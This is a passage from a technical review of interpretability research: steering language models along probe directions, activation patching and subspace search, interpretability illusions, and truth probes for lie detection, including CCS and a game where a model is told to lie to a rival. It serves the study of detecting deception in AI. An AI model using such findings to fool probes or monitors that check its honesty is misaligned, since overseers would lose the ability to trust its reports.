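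This is strong evidence that the network can use the board its activations encode. A general disturbance might make it play badly, but would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a board the researchers chose. The network also could not have memorised the legal moves for boards that no game can reach.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, and a probe on the next layer showed it back in its old colour. Attention had presumably brought in information from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc no longer reverted. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

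Even here, the network may not always rely on its board representation. In the second half of a game, it often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have a simpler way of finding legal moves once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, and they conclude that the network still uses it late in the game. But the edit shows only that the representation can determine the moves, not how much the network depends on it without the edit.

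Interventions on language models have worked too. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for numerical properties such as birth years in the activations of three models answering questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" Editing the subspaces they found changed the models' answers. They used partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the property, so the first direction is a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense.

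### A null result across the Pythia models

*Lagged Coupling* reports largely negative results for six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. In every model, a logistic-regression probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 of 143,000. The experiment then added the probe direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation the probe had read. It measured the change in the margin between the right answer's logit and its strongest rival's, and compared this with pushes of the same length in random directions:

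z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 values outside that range. Four of the five values outside it were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was for the largest model at step 8,000, and that model's z was back within the range by step 16,000.

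Many of these null results are unsurprising. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answer scores had an AUROC of only 0.52, and a model that can't yet do a task may not use the information. The results for the three largest models at the end of training are the most informative, because their answer scores had by then reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97. Their z values were −0.56, 0.45 and −0.56.

The edit also had very small effects. No push of length 1 along the probe's direction changed the margin by more than 0.016 logits, and random directions typically changed it by 0.033 in the largest model. Such small changes would rarely alter an answer. The paper's response is that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. But a large enough push in any direction should disrupt a model, so the flat curves suggest that all the strengths were modest.

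Still, a push of length 1 was not tiny compared with the model's own variation, since activations in the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model typically had a component of about 2.2 along the probe direction. The reported figures imply that a push of 1 shifted the margin by about 0.002 logits. If the effect grows in proportion, a push of 2.2 would shift it by 0.005, so even a change of ordinary size along this direction at this one site would make almost no difference.

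The choice of direction and site is a more serious weakness. The study used a logistic-regression direction, which is a filter, and edited only one site, although Othello-GPT could undo an edit at one layer. The paper defends this choice as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. The result answers that question convincingly, but it is much weaker evidence that the models do not use the variable. Repeating the experiment with the mean difference at several layers would help settle whether they do.

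### Doses and random directions

Pushing activations in random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode what a thing belongs to. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany at every layer, and counted a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". This worked 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

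The control is convincing, but the criterion for success is lenient. The intended answer became the top choice in only 31% of cases, so in some successes a third answer must have ranked above both the original answer and the intended one. Subtracting "France" can count as a success even if the model does not move to "Germany".

Even a random direction can have an effect at high strengths. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from story events classed as social. A random direction reduced such events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Compared with the random push at strength 32, pushing one way along the probe's direction raised them by 34 points, and pushing the other way lowered them by 25. This reversal is good evidence that the direction matters, because the effect of general damage to the model would not be expected to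 reverse with the sign of the push. However, the study tested only one random direction, so it cannot estimate how much the effects of random directions vary.

Pushes of the same length don't disrupt the model equally either, so Sadeghi and Becker matched their effects on unrelated text instead. In another experiment, they steered their three models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. Pushing along the mean difference turned 44, 30 and 18% of errors into abstentions when the model's answers varied between attempts, but at most 5% when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Random directions with the same effect on unrelated text had much less impact on the uncertain errors (1 to 9 points), but when pushed harder, they too affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. Almost any push changes an answer that the model barely prefers, so this selectivity is weak evidence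 that the mean difference encodes the model's uncertainty.

### When a push works through the wrong pathway

Pushing an activation may change the model's answers by activating part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Suppose one number in the activation, h₁, stays between −1 and 1 on all ordinary inputs and affects the rest of the network only through a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ − 3). On those inputs the neuron's output is always 0, so h₁ has no effect on behaviour. Adding 5 to h₁ activates the neuron, and if its output favours the answer "true", the model will start giving that answer. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model ordinarily uses h₁ to represent truth.

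Testing pushes of several sizes would reveal the problem here. Pushes of up to 2 do nothing, and the effect starts only once h₁ passes 3. If the model uses a property, the logits should change even when the push is no larger than the natural difference between the two classes. The final answer is a poor measure because it can stay the same until the logits have changed a lot.

Common interventions push activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with edited ones and found a shift even for simple edits along a mean difference. They also cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. A shift is harmless if it lies only in directions that later layers ignore, but one that activates a hidden pathway can lead to a false conclusion about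 how the model normally works.

To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Most were neurons like the one above, with thresholds just beyond anything the test prompts produced, so the models' answers to those prompts did not change. They then edited activations to switch "he" to "she" or "is" to "are", using several methods, including mean differences at up to five times their natural size. They reran each successful edit with the planted pathways switched off to see whether it had depended on them.

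The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one was a poor way to detect false successes, which are edits that worked through a planted pathway. For pronouns, these edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. A better test was to hold every later neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the preference for that answer remained. This test identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

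In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that hidden pathways of this kind are rare in those models, but the test could have missed pathways that involve only unusual combinations of activations, each within its normal range. Liu and Chen found suspicious cases in an unmodified Qwen model, using edits they had optimised to produce the desired answer.

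### How reliably steering works

Average effects can hide large differences between inputs. Braun (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026) steered a Llama-2 chat model with mean differences on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. The effect varied between questions and was unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences averaged to make the direction were similar from one pair of examples to the next, and when the two classes were well separated along that direction. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

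*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. This and Braun's result seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Braun's measure of separation takes into account how much activations vary within each class. If they vary a lot, the classes can overlap even when their means are far apart.

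Good decoding also does not guarantee good steering. Sakata and colleagues compared four models on the same examples. Their directions identified an organism's group correctly 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded 65% of the time in Llama and only 12% in Qwen. For research topics, decoding was right 53% to 69% of the time, but steering succeeded at most 19% of the time in any of the four models. These failures do not show that the models ignore the information. The directions might match what later layers use in one model but not in another, or later layers might restore the original value from other tokens, as they did in Othello-GPT.

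## Swapping activations and searching for the subspace the model uses

A researcher who steers a network has to choose how much to change its activations. Swapping avoids this choice by taking the new value from the network's own activations on another input. It can also be a stricter test, because a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answers predicts a particular output for each swap, often one that neither input would normally produce.

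### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network solves problems of the form (x + y) × z. A researcher suspects that it first computes the sum s = x + y, holds it in a certain part of its activations, and then multiplies it by z. The test needs two inputs:

A: (2 + 3) × 4 = 20

B: (1 + 6) × 5 = 35

The researcher runs the network on B and saves the part that should hold s. They then run it on A, overwrite that part with the saved values, and run the later layers. If the hypothesis is right, the network now has s = 7 from B and z = 4 from A, so it should answer 28. An answer of 20 would mean that the swap had no effect. An answer of 16 would mean that the part holds only x, 25 that it holds z, and 35 that it holds everything the answer depends on.

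This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind the method, in which an algorithm counts as an explanation of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

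The pair must be chosen so that a part holding only the final answer would fail the test. If B were (1 + 6) × 4, the prediction would still be 28, but such a part would pass because B's answer is also 28. The part must also be small enough for the result to be informative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that copying a whole layer between inputs of the same length always produces B's output, because everything the later layers compute depends on the copied activations.

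### Learning which part to swap

A network need not keep a value in neurons of its own, so swapping neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction or subspace to swap instead. For a direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_A + (v · h_B − v · h_A) v

The new activation has B's value along v and A's values in all perpendicular directions. For a subspace of k dimensions, let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The swap is then

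h′ = h_A + VVᵀ(h_B − h_A)

DAS starts from a random V, performs the swap on many pairs, and adjusts V by gradient descent to raise the probability of the answer that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay frozen. Because DAS selects a subspace by its effect on the output, it seems much closer to a test of use than a probe, which is trained to predict labels. But DAS, like a probe, has weights to train, and the search may find an effect that the network does not normally produce.

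### Date arithmetic in Gemma

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) compared a probe with a subspace found by search, using questions like "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" The main model was Gemma 2 2B, whose residual-stream vectors have 2,304 numbers. The probe predicted the sine and cosine of each date's position on a circle representing the year. At layer 1, near the start of the network, the probe had an R² of 0.98.

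Removing the probe's subspace at that layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 39.5% to 38.9%. In the main experiment, removing a four-dimensional subspace found by search at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The paper's introduction reports an R² of 0.996 at layer 20 next to these results, but the ablations were at layer 1. In three other models, removing subspaces found by search lowered accuracy from 44% or 51% to at most 6%.

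This is good evidence that Gemma can do without the directions the probe reads at layer 1. The subspaces from the erasure methods INLP and LEACE were just as dispensable. The probe's accuracy was also weak evidence of learning, since the same kind of probe had an R² of 0.956 on an untrained Pythia model.

Fadnavis and colleagues also conclude that the model computes with the subspace they found. This is less certain, because their search, which they call DAS, set the activation to zero within a candidate subspace instead of swapping it. They adjusted the subspace according to the model's loss on the right answer. The search must have maximised this loss, so it looked for the four directions whose removal did the most damage. The paper describes the training as minimising the loss, but that would have found a subspace whose removal did little damage. It also reports final values below −100,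 and this kind of loss cannot be negative.

After the ablation, the first token of the answer was never a number, though a model that had only lost track of the dates should still answer with one. The loss on the right answer rose by about 69. Guessing evenly among all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the edited model gave the right answer a probability near zero. Removing the four directions one at a time raised the loss by only 0.08 to 0.51. The much larger joint effect could mean that the directions work as a unit, as the paper argues, or that the search found a combination that disrupts later layers. The random subspaces were not a fair control for such disruption, because ablating them removed a component with about 4% of the activation's length, compared with 19% for the searched subspace.

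The same ablation left the model's accuracy on simple addition and counting questions at 100%, so the damage wasn't completely general. On duration questions with different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%, so the subspace matters beyond the exact prompts used in the search. But it may matter for a reason other than holding a date or a duration. A swap could test this by replacing the four-dimensional component with its value from another question and checking whether the model gives the number of days that the new value implies.

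### What an angle of 88 degrees means

The study also reports that the probe's subspace and the searched one are about 88° apart, which is what chance would produce. For a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions and a fixed subspace of k dimensions, we can choose the axes so that the first k span the subspace. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1, and the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the subspace is the sum of the first k squares, so it averages k/d.

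Two subspaces of k dimensions have k angles between them, one for each matched pair of directions, and by the same argument their squared cosines also average k/d. A typical angle is therefore

θ ≈ arccos √(k/d)

For k = 2 and d = 2,304, √(k/d) is 0.0295, which gives an angle of 88.3°. For k = 4, the angle is 87.6°. The measured averages were 88.3° for k = 2 and 87.9° for k = 4.

Fadnavis and colleagues derive this baseline and conclude that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than a random subspace. This describes the geometry fairly, but an angle close to chance does not show that a subspace is unimportant. The four directions in which the activations varied most were 86.7° from the searched subspace, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The paper's proof that the angle limits the effect of an ablation assumes that activations vary equally in all directions.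 In Gemma's layer 1, about a dozen directions account for most of the variation in the date activations, and even a small overlap in such directions can matter. The evidence that the probe's subspace is dispensable comes from the ablation, and the angle adds little.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

Even a search that uses swaps can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The second number is always 0, so the output always equals the third number, which is x. The first number has no effect on the output.

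Now let x be 1 in input A and 5 in input B, and swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is B's answer, although the swap did not change the third number. Because the direction is diagonal, the swap converts the difference between A's and B's first numbers into a change in the second number, which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected and the second dormant. A search that rewards the right output does not penalize directions that combine the two.

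They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of sentences like these:

A: Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to

B: Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to

Both should end in "Mary". Earlier research found that the model works out whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later attention heads use this position signal to copy the other name. In B the repeated name came first, so the model avoids the first name. If B's signal replaces A's, the model should avoid A's first name, "Mary", and answer "John".

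Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", as a percentage of the original preference, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred "John" on average after the swap.

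| What the swap copies | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Searched MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Searched residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP activation has 3,072 numbers, but the layer's output has only 768, so at least three-quarters of the activation's dimensions cannot affect the output. Most of the effect of the direction found by the search depended on its component in those dimensions. Copying the entire activation slightly strengthened the original preference. A similar test on the direction found in the residual stream removed the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read, and the direction kept most of its effect.

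The MLP may really hold the position signal in two places whose effects cancel, and the swap may have changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Such a direction apparently exists whether or not the layer has learned anything about names.

### The reply

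Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next weights map to zero, so a good description of what a network represents may include such directions. They apply the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful in the three-number network. The component of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that component raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, one-fifth of the full effect, so by this standard the faithful direction would count as an illusion.

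The calculation depends on leaving the component at its shorter length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if the component is rescaled to that length, the output becomes 5 and the direction passes. Wu and colleagues wrongly say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Their broader point still holds, because the diagonal direction also passes after rescaling. This network's output depends on only one direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two. In GPT-2's MLP, the output depends on 768 dimensions, and removing the disconnected part can change the result.

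They also object to the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure, since their own DAS studies often reach much higher scores, and they note that halving a preference means little if the model was almost indifferent. However, GPT-2 originally favoured the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% brings that to roughly 6 to 1. That is a large change for one direction in one layer, even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

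Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give one fact's answer in place of the other's, so the result is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Their criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

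The dispute is partly about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the coordinates of the three-number network can make the diagonal direction look like the faithful one. But they reply that attention heads and MLPs in real models do different jobs, so mixing them this way would give a worse explanation. That is reasonable, and whatever one calls the MLP direction, its effect on the output is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally sends the position signal through that layer.

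### When a part has more effect than the whole

The direction found by the search in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the entire residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between B's activation and A's, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the change in output for a small change in each number in the activation. Copying the whole activation changes the output by about w · Δ. The effects of perpendicular parts of Δ add up to this total, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others change the output in the opposite direction.

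Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, because the swap also moves the second number by 0.35, even though the two inputs don't differ there. If w = (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the new halfway direction changes the output by 0.5 through the dormant pathway.

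The training objective determines whether DAS selects such directions. The usual objective favours them because it rewards ever higher probability for the desired answer. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS in 14 models to match the effect of replacing the entire input, instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output. A larger effect alone is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated the right variable. This also applies to the search in Gemma, which rewarded the largest effect too.

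### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation before swapping part of it, so it can find only values that the network stores in linear subspaces. A more flexible method could transform the activation with a neural network, swap part of the result, and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if this transformation is unrestricted.

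A result like this could hold because, if an activation identifies its input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from that activation. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, just as an expressive probe can learn a task that the network never performed.

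Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the most extreme cases, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. A failed search could mean either that the network does not use the variable or that it stores the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that a match between network and algorithm is uninformative without some assumption about how the network encodes information. Even linear maps may have too much freedom. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear map sometimes matches the algorithm more often than the network gives the right answer.

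### Activations that no input produces

The halfway swap in the three-number network produced (3, 2, 1), but every real input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x). Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions "by construction" stay within the activations that inputs can produce. This example shows that swapping a subspace can produce activations outside that set, because it combines components from different real runs into an activation that may not occur in any run.

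Grant and colleagues raise this concern about interventions in general. To reduce the problem, they add a training penalty that keeps the swapped values closer to natural ones. They have tested the penalty only in simple settings, and it reduces harmless deviations along with harmful ones because they have no principled method for telling the two apart. Liu and Chen note that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows in advance which successful interventions in a real network worked for the right reason, so they planted hidden pathways of their own.

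### Checking a successful swap

After finding a subspace, a researcher can first test it on new inputs, including pairs for which rival algorithms predict different answers. Copying the whole activation at the same place shows how large an effect the network itself produces there. If copying the whole activation has no effect but copying only the subspace has a large one, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation, although signals in the whole activation could also be cancelling each other.

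It also helps to run the same search where it should fail, such as on a network with random weights or for an algorithm the network does not follow. This is the counterpart of a control task. If the search succeeds there too, its original success is weak evidence.

Another possibility is that the subspace holds the final answer rather than an intermediate value. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) addresses this for arithmetic by splitting a learned 22-dimensional subspace in two. Nine dimensions contain all of the subspace's overlap with the output weights for digits. The other 13 still have an orderly numerical structure, so the subspace contains more than a direct copy of the output scores. But this structure is only evidence of what the 13 dimensions encode. Swapping activations in those dimensions alone would better test whether the model uses that information.

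Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since earlier layers cannot affect later ones at the same token without passing through it. They also recommend identifying which components write to the direction and which read from it. These checks supported the position signal in GPT-2. The earlier heads thought to produce the signal wrote to the direction the search found, and that direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the one to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. Wu and colleagues independently traced where the signal appears by swapping activations along a learned direction at different points in the model. The swap gave the predicted answer 11% of the time at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention, and 69% after the whole layer. At the MLP's output, it gave 0%.

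## Truth probes put through the tests

Several properties agree with truth on most ordinary statements, so a successful truth probe may be reading one of them instead:

| What the direction may track | Where it parts from truth |
|---|---|
| The model's own belief | Statements the model has wrong |
| What a typical speaker would say | Popular misconceptions |
| How likely the text is | Likely falsehoods and unlikely truths |
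| The answer the model is about to give | Prompts that tell the model to lie |

For lie detection, it matters most whether a probe tracks belief, because detecting a lie means comparing what a model says with what it believes. Belief is hard to separate from truth because the probe's training labels record whether statements are actually true. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models very probably understood, so truth and belief coincide in their data.

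In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one reason why a model trained to predict text would learn to separate true from false. If true statements tend to appear next to other true ones, and false statements next to other false ones, working out whether one statement is true helps the model predict the next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false linearly. But a feature learned this way might equally represent how reliable the text's author is.

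### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether a model calls a statement true or false. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations one at a time from that run into the original run. Three groups of activations changed the answer in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those in late layers at the final token, where the answer was already determined. They chose the group at the end of the statement as the most likely to represent whether the statement was true.

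They then pushed these activations along probe directions, scaling each direction so that it moved the average false statement to the probe's score for the average true one. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D_false, pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

The table gives effects on statements about Spanish words, which none of the probes were trained on. In each cell, the first number is for pushing false statements towards true, and the second is for pushing true statements towards false. As before, 1 means a complete shift.

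| Probe's training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
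| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

Many of these effects are large, and they are good evidence that the verdict depends on the information these directions carry. The advantage of the mass-mean directions fits the difference between reading and writing directions, though it is much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study of steering for truthfulness also found that the mean difference worked best.

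The last row is a problem for the claim that the directions represent truth. Its probes were trained on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. The mass-mean version still moved false statements roughly 70% of the way to true. Marks and Tegmark suspect this worked because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the interventions on them would have been more informative. The results for the 70B model give some support to the claim that the directions represent truth. When Marks and Tegmark pushed true statements towards false, the truth directions had effects of 0.89 to 1.03, compared with 0.27 and 0.46 for the likelihood directions.

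*How Context Shapes Truth* reports similar steering in newer models. Steering along mass-mean directions switched the model's label on almost all statements, except in a Qwen model. These results come from the layer and steering strength that switched the most labels, so they are a best case.

### From verdicts to answers

Making a model answer a question correctly seems harder than changing its verdict on a statement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Accuracy differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Effects were similar in five more models and again specific to the fitted direction. But the difference between the two extremes doesn't measure how much steering improved accuracy, because pushing the wrong way can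 also lower it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Truth directions specific to one domain worked much better than general ones, and they had more effect where the model was already confident. The paper concludes that steering strengthened correct knowledge the model already had and did not correct its wrong answers.

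*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that steering small models either way along a correctness direction had much the same effect, and the few answers that changed came from a handful of borderline questions. Steering along a refusal direction, however, controlled whether the models began to refuse. The paper's explanation is that a model can always refuse but needs a particular fact to answer correctly. That seems right. Strengthening an internal signal that the model knows the answer can't supply a missing fact, so the null result doesn't rule out that the model uses this signal in other ways, such as to decide whether to hedge.

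### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but hardly changes its subject matter. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test nonlinear probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

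Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the probes' training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in plain statements. Scores below 50% are consistent with a feature such as how strongly "earth" and "sun" are associated, because it would rate a sentence similarly with or without "not".

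Marks and Tegmark saw signs of such a feature inside the 13B model. In its early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned only in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, and that a more abstract feature becomes prominent afterwards.

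Levinstein and Herrmann therefore showed that particular probes fail, not that models lack a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark's probes did well on negated statements about Spanish words after training on statements about cities and their negations. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier designed to handle negation, which gets 94% of simple statements right. To find the classifier's truth direction, the paper regresses activations on both whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation, then keeps only the part for truth. Success on negations makes it unlikely that the probes just track how closely words are associated, but they could still track common belief, because people who believe a statement also reject its negation.

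### Searching for knowledge without labels

Researchers can label statements as true, but they can't label what a model believes, and on some questions they don't know the truth either. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the logic of truth. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote a text x⁺ that answers "Yes" and a text x⁻ that answers "No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then trains a linear probe p to minimise the average of

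L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Always answering ½ would achieve that, so the loss has a second term that is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of ½ give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and the five models without an unfair advantage, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method that finds knowledge missing from a model's answers should produce this result, but the wrong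 answers didn't mislead most of the other models.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting knowledge. Let h(q) be any property of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then the first term is [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0, so every such property gives the minimum loss. They also prove, for a symmetrised version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into a classifier for any other property without changing it.

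The theorems don't establish which probe training will find, or whether that probe can be linear. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes classified prompts perfectly by the added word. Such a probe has to compute an XOR, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the model represents the XOR linearly, as language models often seem to do.

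In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" match. Another experiment avoids this problem by leaving out Alice's answer for the text in question. Its prompt explained that she always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that CCS can find what a simulated speaker would say, although two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

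Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. On ordinary prompts, that feature may well be the right answer, which would explain the accuracy Burns and colleagues reported. The conclusion also fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

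Adding more logical conditions might not help, since a simulated character's beliefs can be consistent too. Collin Burns has argued that a model will contain few features that behave like consistent beliefs, so researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires modelling the views of many groups. Their experiments don't settle how many there are. A logistic-regression probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment, but people must be able to supply those labels.

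### Truth or the answer about to be given

When a model is honest, its answer matches the truth, so a probe trained on honest answers could be tracking either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separates the two with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials but opposite on rival trials, where a probe's AUROC for one is therefore exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

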